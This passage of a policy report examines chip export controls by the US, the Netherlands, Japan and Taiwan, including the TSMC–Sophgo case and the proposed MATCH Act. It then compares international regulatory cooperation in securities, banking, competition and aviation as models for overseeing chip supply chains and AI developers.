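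The strongest objection is that refusing a sale does not establish what happened. Prosecutors will still need customs records from Malaysia and witnesses in Singapore, and those governments may be less willing to help after being named as diversion risks. The rule may also block sales to many lawful buyers, as the reported shipment halt suggests, because suppliers that face penalties for guessing wrong have little reason to sell to unfamiliar customers.

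American policy towards China also makes the rule harder to defend abroad. Since January 2026, BIS has considered case by case whether to license sales of certain chips directly to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American users, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. A Malaysian minister could reasonably ask why a data centre in Johor should turn away a Chinese customer that Washington might allow to buy the same chips for use in China. BIS could answer that both routes need a licence, so it decides how much computing power China gets either way.

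The rule's force depends on how much buyers need American chips. The *Financial Times* reported that China's leading AI companies still rely heavily on Nvidia to train their main models, despite Beijing's efforts to develop alternatives. If Chinese chips improve enough, a data centre in Malaysia could use them to serve Chinese customers without BIS's permission, and American officials could not ask through the chip supplier who those customers were.

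## Allied countries that adopted their own chip controls

BIS enforces its November rule from outside, through suppliers that need American chips. Another country can instead put the same goods on its own control list and have its own officials decide on licences, inspect exporters and prosecute offenders. The Netherlands and Japan have done this since 2023 for chipmaking machines. Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, began tightening its own list in 2025. Singapore, by contrast, declined to enforce American controls in the Megaspeed case.

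When a country adopts a matching rule, the export itself becomes an offence there, so its prosecutors, unlike Singapore's, need not rely on false declarations. The export also meets the test of dual unlawfulness because it is illegal in both countries, and investigators can compel the exporter's records themselves.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not do this

Governments already had a forum for agreeing on common lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses. This forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was founded in 1996 and has 42 member states, including the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides on its own licence applications.

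Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can add an item to its control list only by consensus, and Russia is a member. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many of the other members have cut off its supply of chips, so it has little reason to approve new controls on making them. The founding text also rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states, so it is poorly suited to rules aimed at China's chip industry. Taiwan is not a member. Even a unanimous decision would leave licensing to each government, so one member could refuse every sale of a machine to China while another approved them all.

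The Netherlands and Japan acted under national law. EU countries normally share one list of dual-use goods, but the EU regulation lets a member state control additional items for public security reasons.

### What the Netherlands and Japan adopted

In October 2022 the United States barred its own chip equipment makers from supplying advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and barred Americans from servicing machines there. Foreign competitors could still supply those factories. The US government asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose similar limits, and the three reached an understanding in January 2023 that they never published.

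The Dutch rules mostly concern one company, ASML, which makes lithography machines that use light to print circuits onto silicon. ASML makes all of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and most of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japan's rules cover several companies that make equipment for many steps of chip production.

| Year | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
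| 2019 | Stops EUV sales to China | |
| 2023 | Requires a licence for the best DUV machines from 1 September | Controls 23 types of equipment from July |
| 2024 | Adds two older DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i, from 7 September | Consults on further controls in April |
| 2025 | Adds some measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April | Adds more than a dozen semiconductor-related items in April |

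The Dutch dates come from the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) and the government's later announcements. The information on Japan's later steps comes from *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*, a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times that draws on Reuters for the 2023 measure.

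On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had already used its new powers to partly revoke a licence to ship two of its best DUV models to China. The revocation affected only a few customers, because the machines could be exported without a licence until September 2023 and ASML had shipped many of them before the revocation.

The three countries' rules still differ, especially over maintenance.

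| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule name China? | Yes | No | No, but exports to 42 friendly countries and territories are simpler |
| Usual answer for an advanced Chinese factory | Refusal | Depends on the application | Depends on the application |
| Servicing machines already in such a factory | Americans need a licence | Allowed | Allowed |

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Dutch and Japanese companies may service tools in Chinese factories even if they can no longer sell the same tools there. Lithography machines need constant upkeep, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that output would suffer after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. A ban on new machines limits how fast China can expand production, and a ban on servicing would also reduce its current output.

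### How the suppliers shaped the bargain

An export control is easy to enforce when one company dominates the exports. A deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine costs tens of millions of euros and is installed by ASML's engineers, so the Dutch government can trace each one by asking ASML. These machines are also much harder to hide than thousands of small servers smuggled through front companies, because they need ASML's staff to run well.

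But a government with one such company has strong reasons to protect it. ASML is Europe's most valuable company, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026), and its sales reached €32.7 billion in 2025. American officials had leverage too, because ASML makes the light sources for its machines in California and cannot easily replace them.

The Japanese bargain was different because Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron compete directly with American ones such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. If only the Americans had stopped selling, Japanese firms could have taken their customers. Japan also has Nikon, the only company besides the Dutch firm ASML that makes the immersion DUV machines China needs most. A Dutch rule without a Japanese one would have left China another supplier, which helps explain why the two governments acted within weeks of each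 other in 2023.

### Exemptions for countries that match

US law gives allies a practical reason to adopt their own rules, because BIS often withdraws its licence requirement where a country controls the same goods.

The clearest example is the Dutch takeover of export licensing for two older ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i. Normally, US controls cover a foreign-made machine going to China only if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. In October 2023 BIS removed that threshold for these two models when they were bound for advanced factories. ASML then needed US permission to ship Dutch machines, and Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. The American rule exempted machines that the exporting country controls itself.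 In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing by adding both models to its own control list, using the American wording for the lithography controls.

That same week, BIS created an exemption called Implemented Export Controls, which lets companies send certain chip-making and quantum equipment without a US licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. In December 2024 it claimed authority over many more foreign-made tools going to China but exempted those from Japan, the Netherlands and some thirty other countries. It did not exempt tools from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

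The exemption lets an ally's own officials decide on each sale and spares the exporter from applying to two governments. It is less useful to the United States if the ally grants licences generously. BIS can withdraw the exemption, but that would reopen the dispute over sovereignty that the exemption settled.

These exemptions cover goods, and an ally that matches an equipment list does not also adopt the Entity List. For example, Bosch, the German engineering company, shipped about $72 million of phone sensors and software to Huawei without a license between 2020 and 2024. It agreed in 2026 to a $36 million BIS penalty, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Bosch had reported itself and cooperated, but the penalty was still half the value of the shipments. Ordinary phone sensors are not normally on European control lists, so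 German officials probably had no case of their own.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

Taiwan's TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after the United States barred chip factories that use American technology from making advanced chips for it. In 2024, TSMC chips were found in Huawei's AI processors.

1. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart for analysis, found a TSMC-made chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and told TSMC, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered in Huawei AI*.
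2. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments, Evertiq reported. It matched the chip to a design that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered, and stopped shipping to Sophgo.
3. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips for AI made with its 7-nanometre or more advanced processes.
4. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

It is somewhat unclear what first alerted TSMC. Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* also mentions a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's processor. Both accounts could be true if the order prompted a report and the laboratory's finding confirmed it.

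According to TechSpot, Reuters' sources said that Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reported that Sophgo denied any connection with the Huawei investigation and said it had given TSMC evidence of this.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions, so a fine of that size implies sales of at least $500 million. By comparison, the disk maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). No penalty against TSMC is publicly known as of early December 2026.

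Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching the Sophgo design. Each Ascend 910B has a total processing performance of about 5,000, close to that of Nvidia's A100. If most of the three million ended up in working processors, their combined computing power would be about four times that of the 240,000 Nvidia chips in the largest smuggling estimate. In 2025, TechInsights again found TSMC-made chips, this time in the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). These may have come from the same stock.

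The first solid evidence came from a private laboratory that examined a Huawei processor. TSMC had the order files, and the Taiwanese government could have forced the company to hand them over. But Huawei was not yet on Taiwan's own list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese officials probably had few grounds to charge anyone. The US government could act immediately because TSMC depends on American equipment.

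### Taiwan's own list

Taiwan requires permits to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. Its International Trade Administration, part of the economics ministry, keeps a list of these goods and a list of foreign organisations that exporters need a permit to supply. Both lists have grown since the Sophgo case.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, join the list of organisations |
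| February 2026 | 18 more types of goods need a permit, including advanced chip-making equipment |
| April 2026 | 65 organisations added, 8 removed |
| June 2026 | 145 organisations added, 6 removed |

*Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (Focus Taiwan, 2025) reported that the ministry had confirmed the two companies' addition in June 2025. *Taiwan SHTC List* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the new goods. The 2026 figures come from Global Trade Alert's *Strategic High-Tech Commodities (SHTC) Export Entity Management List updated (June 2026)* (2026) and its April entry.

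In August 2026 Wang Tsai-yi, a fellow at the Taiwanese think tank DSET, pointed out that many well-known Chinese technology companies and research institutes were still missing from Taiwan's list of organisations. Focus Taiwan reported that a Taiwanese exporter may face no liability under Taiwan's end-user rules if it supplies a company that is on the American list but not the Taiwanese one.

Taiwan did not treat unauthorized exports of AI servers to China as a crime in itself, so its prosecutors had to use other local laws in the cases that began in 2026. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin said in October that Taiwan would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its export control list, making such exports a criminal offence (The Straits Times, *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*). The penalty would be up to five years in prison (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server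 exports to China with five-year prison terms*). Kung gave no start date.

Taiwan made this commitment in its 2026 trade agreement with the United States. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reported in November that the ministry also plans to align its rules with the foreign direct product rule, the US rule for goods made abroad with American technology. The ministry has not published a text. In practice, alignment may mean only that Taiwan will control the same chips.

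BIS has tightened its direct control over TSMC. Under the November 2026 rule, a chip factory must presume that a logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip if it has enough transistors, unless an approved designer attests otherwise. Designers headquartered in China generally cannot overcome the presumption themselves. The rule closes the route Sophgo allegedly used, but it also affects chips for phones and cars. TSMC has reportedly held back some shipments to Chinese and other customers while it checks them, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

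### The MATCH Act

American officials soon wanted more than the 2023 agreement provided. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that the new Trump administration had pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to limit maintenance of chipmaking tools in China. That October, the House of Representatives' committee on China found that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of tools from five leading suppliers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Most of the purchases were legal. The committee complained that differences between the three countries' rules let foreign firms make sales that American firms could not.

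In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would turn the informal bargain into a deadline. The procedure in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) has four main steps:

- US agencies identify the essential equipment and the Chinese factories to cut off, and start negotiating with the allies that make such equipment.
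- The allies have 240 days to adopt controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones, including a presumption that officials will refuse licences. The Commerce Department can extend this once, by up to 60 days.
- If an ally does not comply, the department must apply US controls to that ally's exports and to servicing. It may do so by removing existing exemptions.
- If the ally later complies, the agencies may lift those controls. If the ally weakens its rules again, or grants licences too freely, the department must restore them within 60 days of that finding.

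The Senate version of the bill gave allies 150 days, with an extension of up to 90 days, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They softened one provision so that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The measure was not yet law.

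### Allied objections

The Dutch government has campaigned openly against the bill. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma lobbied Congress and the US commerce secretary in June, and told parliament in November that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask the administration not to enforce it. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. There is little sign of a similar public campaign by Japan.

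Sovereignty is the main Dutch argument. In written answers to parliament, Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, accepted the security concerns about China but said that each country is responsible for its own export law. He added that EU rules are neutral between countries and require officials to judge each application on its merits, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of refusal for China. The Dutch copied American wording in 2024, so they can hardly object to matching American controls as such. They object to the deadline and to the prospect that Washington would review how Dutch officials decide individual cases.

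The second objection is lost sales. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. ASML expects all its business in China to be only about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, so the estimate presumably includes machines that Chinese customers would stop buying if nobody could maintain them. The softer servicing provision may reduce the loss, depending on how many licences BIS grants. Dassen and ASML's chief executive also argue that a ban would speed up China's development of its own chipmaking tools. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* adds that a Chinese company could hire ASML's local staff and take apart the unserviced machines to learn how they work.

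Allies also fear retaliation. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their first rule, China said it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. China has since issued a decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial effect, and it plans a list of foreign organisations that help carry out such laws, according to *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026). If ASML obeyed the MATCH Act, it could be put on that list. The minister declined to speculate about what China would do.

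Japan has faced Chinese trade measures more recently, though over a different dispute. In September 2026 China began demanding deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of a Japanese chip-making chemical. China cited dumping, but Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, noted that relations had been strained since the Japanese prime minister's remarks about defending Taiwan.

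Critics of the bill also point to the Nvidia chips that BIS may license for China. Congress may partly address this criticism, because the same defence bill is due to include a measure blocking sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

### What China could still buy

China's share of ASML's machine sales rose sharply after the first Dutch DUV rule.

| Period | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Dutch rules at the time |
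|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | EUV only |
| 2024 | About 40% | Best DUV machines, then two older models from September |
| 2025 | 33% | Measuring tools added in April |
| July to September 2026 | 23% | No further change |

Other reports put China's share of ASML's sales at 29.1 percent for 2025, probably because they include servicing income. The later fall in the share is also misleading because ASML's total sales are growing quickly, from €32.7 billion in 2025 to an expected €44–45 billion in 2026. On those figures, its sales to China would fall only from about €9.5 billion to about €9 billion.

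Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, which means they added at least 170 while the Dutch controls were in force. Many were models the rules still allowed, and Chinese companies had good reason to buy early in case the rules tightened again. IO+ reported that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, so a new sales ban would take a long time to affect them.

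Japan's five largest chip toolmakers sold 1.47 trillion yen (about $9 billion) of equipment in China in the year to March 2026, down 10 or 12 percent from the year before (Global Times' report gives inconsistent figures). China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from 50 percent in the spring of 2024 to 27 percent in early 2026. Nikkei Asia, which compiled the figures, attributed the decline to Beijing's support for China's own industry. Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, according to the broker Bernstein.

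The controls had a clearer effect on the best machines. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China. In June 2026 American officials were reportedly concerned that one had reached China anyway, which ASML denied. Without EUV, SMIC has to make Huawei's processors on DUV machines by repeating steps, and industry insiders estimate that only about 40 percent of the chips work, compared with the usual 80 percent. SMIC therefore has to process about twice as many wafers to get the same number of usable chips. The 340 DUV machines partly make up for this, because a factory with more machines can process more wafers.

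## Cooperation in competition, securities, banking and aviation supervision

A country that adopts its own chip controls can compel its exporters' records, but it depends on foreign authorities for everything else. Supervisors of stock markets, banks, mergers and aircraft have had this problem for decades, often with a few large firms that keep their records in one country. An authority may help a foreign one because an agreement binds it, because it wants help in return, because the foreign authority controls a valuable market, or because it trusts the foreign authority with secrets. In these older fields, binding agreements have mattered less than the other three reasons.

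### How the securities memorandum works

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is the worldwide body of stock market regulators. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted to trace terrorist money across borders, and IOSCO's members agreed on a single memorandum of understanding. It had 131 signatories by February 2026, according to IOSCO's *2026 Work Program* (2026). The United States, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and China have joined, so the main governments in the Megaspeed case already help each other routinely, but only in securities cases.

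IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) sets out the procedure for cooperation between securities regulators. For example, Singapore's regulator might suspect that someone traded on inside information through a New York broker.

1. It writes to a named office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator. The letter gives the facts, the laws that may have been broken, the records it wants and how they would help.
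2. The SEC hands over what it has. It also uses its own powers to obtain bank and brokerage records and to find out who really controls the accounts.
3. The SEC questions witnesses if asked. Where US law allows, a Singaporean official can attend and supply questions.
4. Singapore can use the material for the purposes in its request, including in public civil proceedings and to assist a criminal prosecution. It needs the SEC's consent for any other use.
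5. If someone makes a legally enforceable demand for the documents, Singapore must warn the SEC before complying and claim any exemption that applies.

The SEC can refuse a request if helping would break US law or harm the public interest, if the request does not follow the memorandum, or if American authorities have already prosecuted or punished the same people over the same matter. It must give its reasons. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the conduct would have been legal in the United States.

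Under terms like these, US authorities would have had to give Singapore's police a reason for withholding help in the Supermicro case. In July 2025 they could have cited the public interest but not a parallel prosecution, because they did not charge anyone until March 2026.

| | Securities memorandum | AI and chip cases |
|---|---|---|
| Must the conduct be unlawful in both countries? | No | Often, or at least similar to something unlawful |
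| Must a refusal come with reasons? | Yes | No general rule |
| Who checks that a partner is able to help? | Foreign regulators, before it joins | Usually nobody |
| Volume | 6,359 exchanges of information in 2024 | About ten requests a year for the FTC's files |

### Why members had to change their laws

The memorandum is not binding, and earlier non-binding agreements had a poor reputation. In the 1980s, regulators often signed bilateral memoranda while admitting that they had no legal power to share information and promising only to seek that power, according to *Outsourcing and third-party relationships* (Silvers, 2021), a letter to the Financial Stability Board with two academic studies attached.

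IOSCO reversed the order by requiring applicants to show first, statute by statute, that they can obtain the records and send them abroad. A team of regulators from other countries checks the answers. Many applicants have had to create exceptions to bank secrecy laws, or to blocking laws, which make it an offence to give evidence to foreign officials. Switzerland, long known for bank secrecy, joined only in 2010. South Korea and Uruguay were once on a list of members that had promised to seek the powers they lacked, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO’s Fight*.

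Governments accepted this because staying out put them at a disadvantage. In 2005 IOSCO gave its members five years to sign or risk losing their votes, and the International Monetary Fund considers membership when it assesses a country's financial system. In Silvers's typical timeline, just over a year passes between the first political pressure and the signature, and parliament changes the law in that time.

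IOSCO counted 526 exchanges of information in 2006 and 63,000 in total by the end of 2024. A handbook in force since October 2024 sets deadlines for dealing with members that fail to help, and IOSCO can expel a member that no longer meets the terms. By contrast, privacy authorities sign joint statements without anyone first examining the laws they operate under, and they report much the same obstacles that IOSCO's applicants had to remove.

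### What happened to enforcement

Regulators joined the memorandum in different years, so Silvers could compare foreign firms listed in the United States before and after their home regulators applied to join. The first study covered 1,652 such firms between 1995 and 2010. The SEC took action in 0.63 percent of firm-years without the memorandum and 1.92 percent of those with it.

Part of that increase could have other causes, since the SEC also gained money and powers after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. After controlling for factors such as a firm's size and past lawsuits, Silvers found that the odds of SEC action were 2.79 times as high under the memorandum. Also controlling for country and year reduced this to 2.18. The result barely changed when Silvers left out British and Canadian firms, or the countries that joined first.

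The effect is large, but it is based on 173 enforcement actions, and the study could not show which of them relied on foreign evidence. Whether a multilateral agreement is better than a bilateral one is also less clear. Silvers (2018), in *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes*, reported no discernible effect from bilateral memoranda. The fuller study found no effect from a single bilateral agreement with the SEC, but firms from countries with a second one had about three times the odds of facing action. Few countries signed new bilateral agreements in those years, so the data cannot show which type is better.

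Investors seem to have valued the change. The gap between a share's buying and selling prices tends to widen when traders fear that the other side is better informed. For shares traded outside a company's home country, this gap narrowed by 18 to 35 percent relative to purely domestic shares once both countries' regulators had joined. The second study found that shareholdings between pairs of countries were 11 percent higher after both had joined. Silvers puts this at roughly $1.8 trillion.

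### Where the securities model fits AI companies

This cooperation has succeeded mostly because regulators trust each other to keep information secret and need each other's help. Nearly every country has banks and brokers whose records another country will want. The SEC sent fewer than 600 of the 4,803 requests made in 2017, so many other regulators benefited too. In AI cases, requests would mostly go one way, to the United States.

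AI incidents also differ from securities cases in who holds the evidence. A broker must keep trading records by law and usually has no stake in a customer's crime, whereas an AI agent's logs belong to the company under suspicion. Chip cases are closer to securities cases, because banks, shipping firms and customs offices in several countries each hold part of a server's sales and shipping history.

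A newer version of the memorandum covers telephone and internet records, audit papers and help with freezing assets, according to SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*, a summary by Hong Kong's regulator. Of these, the internet records come closest to what an AI investigator would need. But far fewer regulators have signed the newer version than the original. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain brought the number to 30, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*.

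Regulators could use the existing memorandum to investigate AI and chip companies that sell shares. If Nvidia or Supermicro misled investors about sales to China, a foreign regulator whose own securities laws covered the case could ask the SEC for records. The same would apply to a listed AI developer that hid a serious incident. The memorandum would cover only what the company had told investors, and regulators may be slow to use it this way. In 2025 IOSCO found that its members made limited use of existing channels for crypto firms, although most large crypto firms operate worldwide.

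Another limit is that the memorandum covers investigations, not routine inspections. China joined in 2007, but for years American inspectors could not examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In the World Federation of Exchanges' *Political interference threatens advances in cross-border market regulation*, a former securities regulator supported the inspections but warned that politics could damage cooperation between regulators. Congress still passed a law in 2020 that threatened to bar the companies from American markets. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator reported complete access for the first time. The United States used control of its market to get access that ordinary cooperation had not secured, and BIS is now trying to use control of the chip supply in a similar way to get customer records from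 data centres.

### Supervisory colleges and the 2008 crisis

The largest banks operate in dozens of countries, but one home supervisor oversees the whole banking group. A supervisory college brings the home supervisor together with supervisors from the other countries where the bank has important business. The home supervisor chairs the meetings and usually works most closely with a small core of members. Members compare capital and cash reserves, plan inspections and discuss the bank's weak points, often through a secure website. Memoranda between the members protect the information they share.

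An early college, for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), failed badly. BCCI had its legal seats in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but ran much of its business from London. Supervisors from several countries formed the college in the late 1980s, but none of them was responsible for the whole bank. They closed the bank in July 1991 after auditors had uncovered massive fraud. The following year the Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors agree common standards, declared that a country could restrict or refuse a foreign bank if nobody at home supervised the entire group. This gave home countries a reason to supervise whole groups properly, because their banks could otherwise lose access to foreign markets.

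In April 2008 an international forum of financial authorities called for a college of supervisors for each of the largest global financial firms by the end of the year. The worst of the financial crisis came in September. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors of Fortis, a bank based in both countries, knew each other well. On 28 September Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to invest €11.2 billion in Fortis. Five days later the Dutch state bought the bank's Dutch businesses, and the group broke up along national lines.

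The Icelandic bank Landsbanki had taken savings from about 300,000 people in Britain through a local branch supervised mainly by Iceland. When the bank collapsed in October 2008, the British government froze its assets under an anti-terrorism law. A review for the European Commission, led by the former central banker Jacques de Larosière, concluded in 2009 that supervisors had often failed to discuss their own banks' weaknesses with each other frankly and early enough.

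They stayed silent because a home supervisor who admits that a bank may fail gives every other country a reason to seize the assets within its reach. Supervisors abroad have to protect local savers first. Members had shared information freely for years, but doing so became dangerous once somebody had to bear a loss.

The EU responded by requiring bank supervisors to cooperate. Its colleges of supervisors must now try to agree on how much capital a bank needs, and the European Banking Authority can settle some disputes. In 2014 the euro countries went further and put their largest banks under the supervision of the European Central Bank. Elsewhere, groups of authorities plan for the failure of each major bank, but the bank's home authorities still decide what to do. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged a sale to UBS and set aside the plan that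 Swiss and foreign authorities had prepared.

A supervisory college for OpenAI or Anthropic could include the AI Office, the FTC and the authorities of countries such as Britain and Australia. Its chair would have much less power than a bank's home supervisor, because the FTC investigates particular suspicions and has no team that routinely examines AI developers. Judging by the 2008 financial crisis, the college would be most useful for comparing test results in quiet periods and least useful in the days after a serious breach, when the home government might fear that foreign regulators would penalize the company.

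The supervisory college model suits chip export controls better. A college for Nvidia's supply chain could bring together BIS and the customs authorities of Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, since each holds records the others need. It would still be fragile. BIS has threatened measures against countries that tolerate evasion, so a member that discovered a large diversion might hesitate to report it to the others.

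### Why merging companies let regulators compare files

Competition authorities share confidential information primarily through company waivers, according to Kastlová. The International Competition Network, an informal group of authorities from 129 jurisdictions, publishes a model waiver for mergers. In a 2019 survey of 62 authorities, members named it among the network's most useful products.

Merging companies readily sign waivers that let competition authorities share their confidential information, because in many countries they cannot complete a large deal until the authority approves it, and delay is expensive. Authorities that can read each other's files are less likely to ask for the same analysis twice or to demand conflicting remedies.

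In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, the British chip designer, for $40 billion. The FTC sued to stop the deal in December 2021 and announced that its staff had worked closely with the authorities of the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. Authorities that share files can still reach different decisions. In 2001 the US Justice Department was prepared to let General Electric buy Honeywell, with conditions, but the European Commission blocked the deal.

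Members of a price-fixing cartel have the opposite interest. They benefit from delay, and evidence that reaches a second authority can lead to another fine, claims for damages and, in some countries, prison. The main exception is the company that confesses first in return for immunity. It often confesses to several authorities at once, so it loses little by letting them talk to each other.

An AI developer under investigation for a breach is more like the cartel member, while a company that needs a licence under the November chip rule is more like the merging firms. BIS could offer faster decisions to data centres that let it share their customer lists with the host government. Malaysia's trade ministry could then identify some of the Chinese customers before its new law passes. A developer that wants several countries' testing institutes to examine a new model before release might sign a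 waiver for similar reasons.

### Binding agreements and comity

Some governments have signed treaties on competition cases. Kastlová lists twelve among the countries in her study, the oldest between Germany and the United States in 1976. Most cover only non-confidential information. Even the stronger ones leave national secrecy laws in place and let a country weigh its own interests before answering a request. The draft EU-Britain agreement, which the Commission adopted in May 2025, still requires a company's consent before authorities exchange its information.

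A 1999 agreement between the United States and Australia goes further by letting each side use its powers to gather evidence for the other and hand over confidential files. US law allows this help even where the conduct would be legal in the United States, whereas the SAFE WEB Act does not clearly allow that for the FTC's consumer work. In 2020 the two countries, along with Britain, Canada and New Zealand, adopted a model agreement for this kind of assistance. These five countries are close allies with similar legal systems, so their cooperation is little evidence of what the United States would accept from Malaysia or China.

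The treaties also provide for two forms of comity. Under *negative comity*, an authority considers another country's important interests before it acts. Under *positive comity*, it asks the other country to act against harmful conduct on that country's territory. The conduct must be illegal there, and the other country may decline the request.

In 1997 the US Justice Department asked the European Commission to investigate whether European airlines were favouring Amadeus, a booking system they owned, over its American rival Sabre. The request led Air France to promise Sabre equal treatment, but not until 2000. Authorities have rarely made formal requests of this kind since.

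Countries tend to set aside negative comity when they want to protect an important company. In 1997, the FTC cleared Boeing's merger with its rival McDonnell Douglas. The European Commission threatened to block it, and President Bill Clinton hinted at trade retaliation. The Commission approved the merger after Boeing promised not to enforce exclusive supply contracts with three American airlines. The Commission won this concession because Boeing needed to sell aircraft in Europe. The EU has the same leverage over American AI companies, and the US could again threaten to retaliate.

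### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have long relied on the regulator in the manufacturer's country. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines a new Boeing design in detail, and the EU's regulator, EASA, examines Airbus designs. Under a treaty in force since 2011, each then accepts much of the other's work and concentrates its own review on selected points. Both sides gain because each has a large manufacturer that wants to sell in the other's market.

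The system failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on the reading of a single sensor. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 killed 346 people.

Other countries then stopped relying on the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA still insisted that it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March.

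In April the FAA invited foreign authorities to examine how it had approved the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, among them those of the EU, China, Indonesia and Singapore. Its October report made twelve recommendations. The reviewers found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete system. Boeing had described it in fragments to separate groups of FAA staff, so the agency did not understand what the software could do. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the agency's behalf, and there were signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of them.

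In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can take over a critical function without a pilot's command, and tightened the FAA's control over company employees who work on its behalf. EASA did its own review of the Boeing 737 MAX before letting it return in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and has since looked more closely at Boeing designs. The Chinese authority had taken part in a joint review with the FAA and EASA, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

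The treaty did not oblige any country to keep accepting the FAA's judgement. The FAA opened its files to foreign experts after it had lost their confidence, and Boeing could not sell the aircraft worldwide without foreign approval. The FAA therefore cooperated mainly because other countries controlled access to their markets, and mutual benefit was the reason to rebuild the arrangement afterwards.

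Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was probably the closest AI equivalent of a grounding, and it also brought quick concessions. But European regulators oversee no AI developer comparable to Airbus, whose access to the American market depends on those regulators doing good work, so the United States has less to gain from a reciprocal arrangement. The Netherlands has more to offer in chips because of ASML. AI developers also generally do not need a certificate before releasing a model, so foreign experts have no approval file to review.

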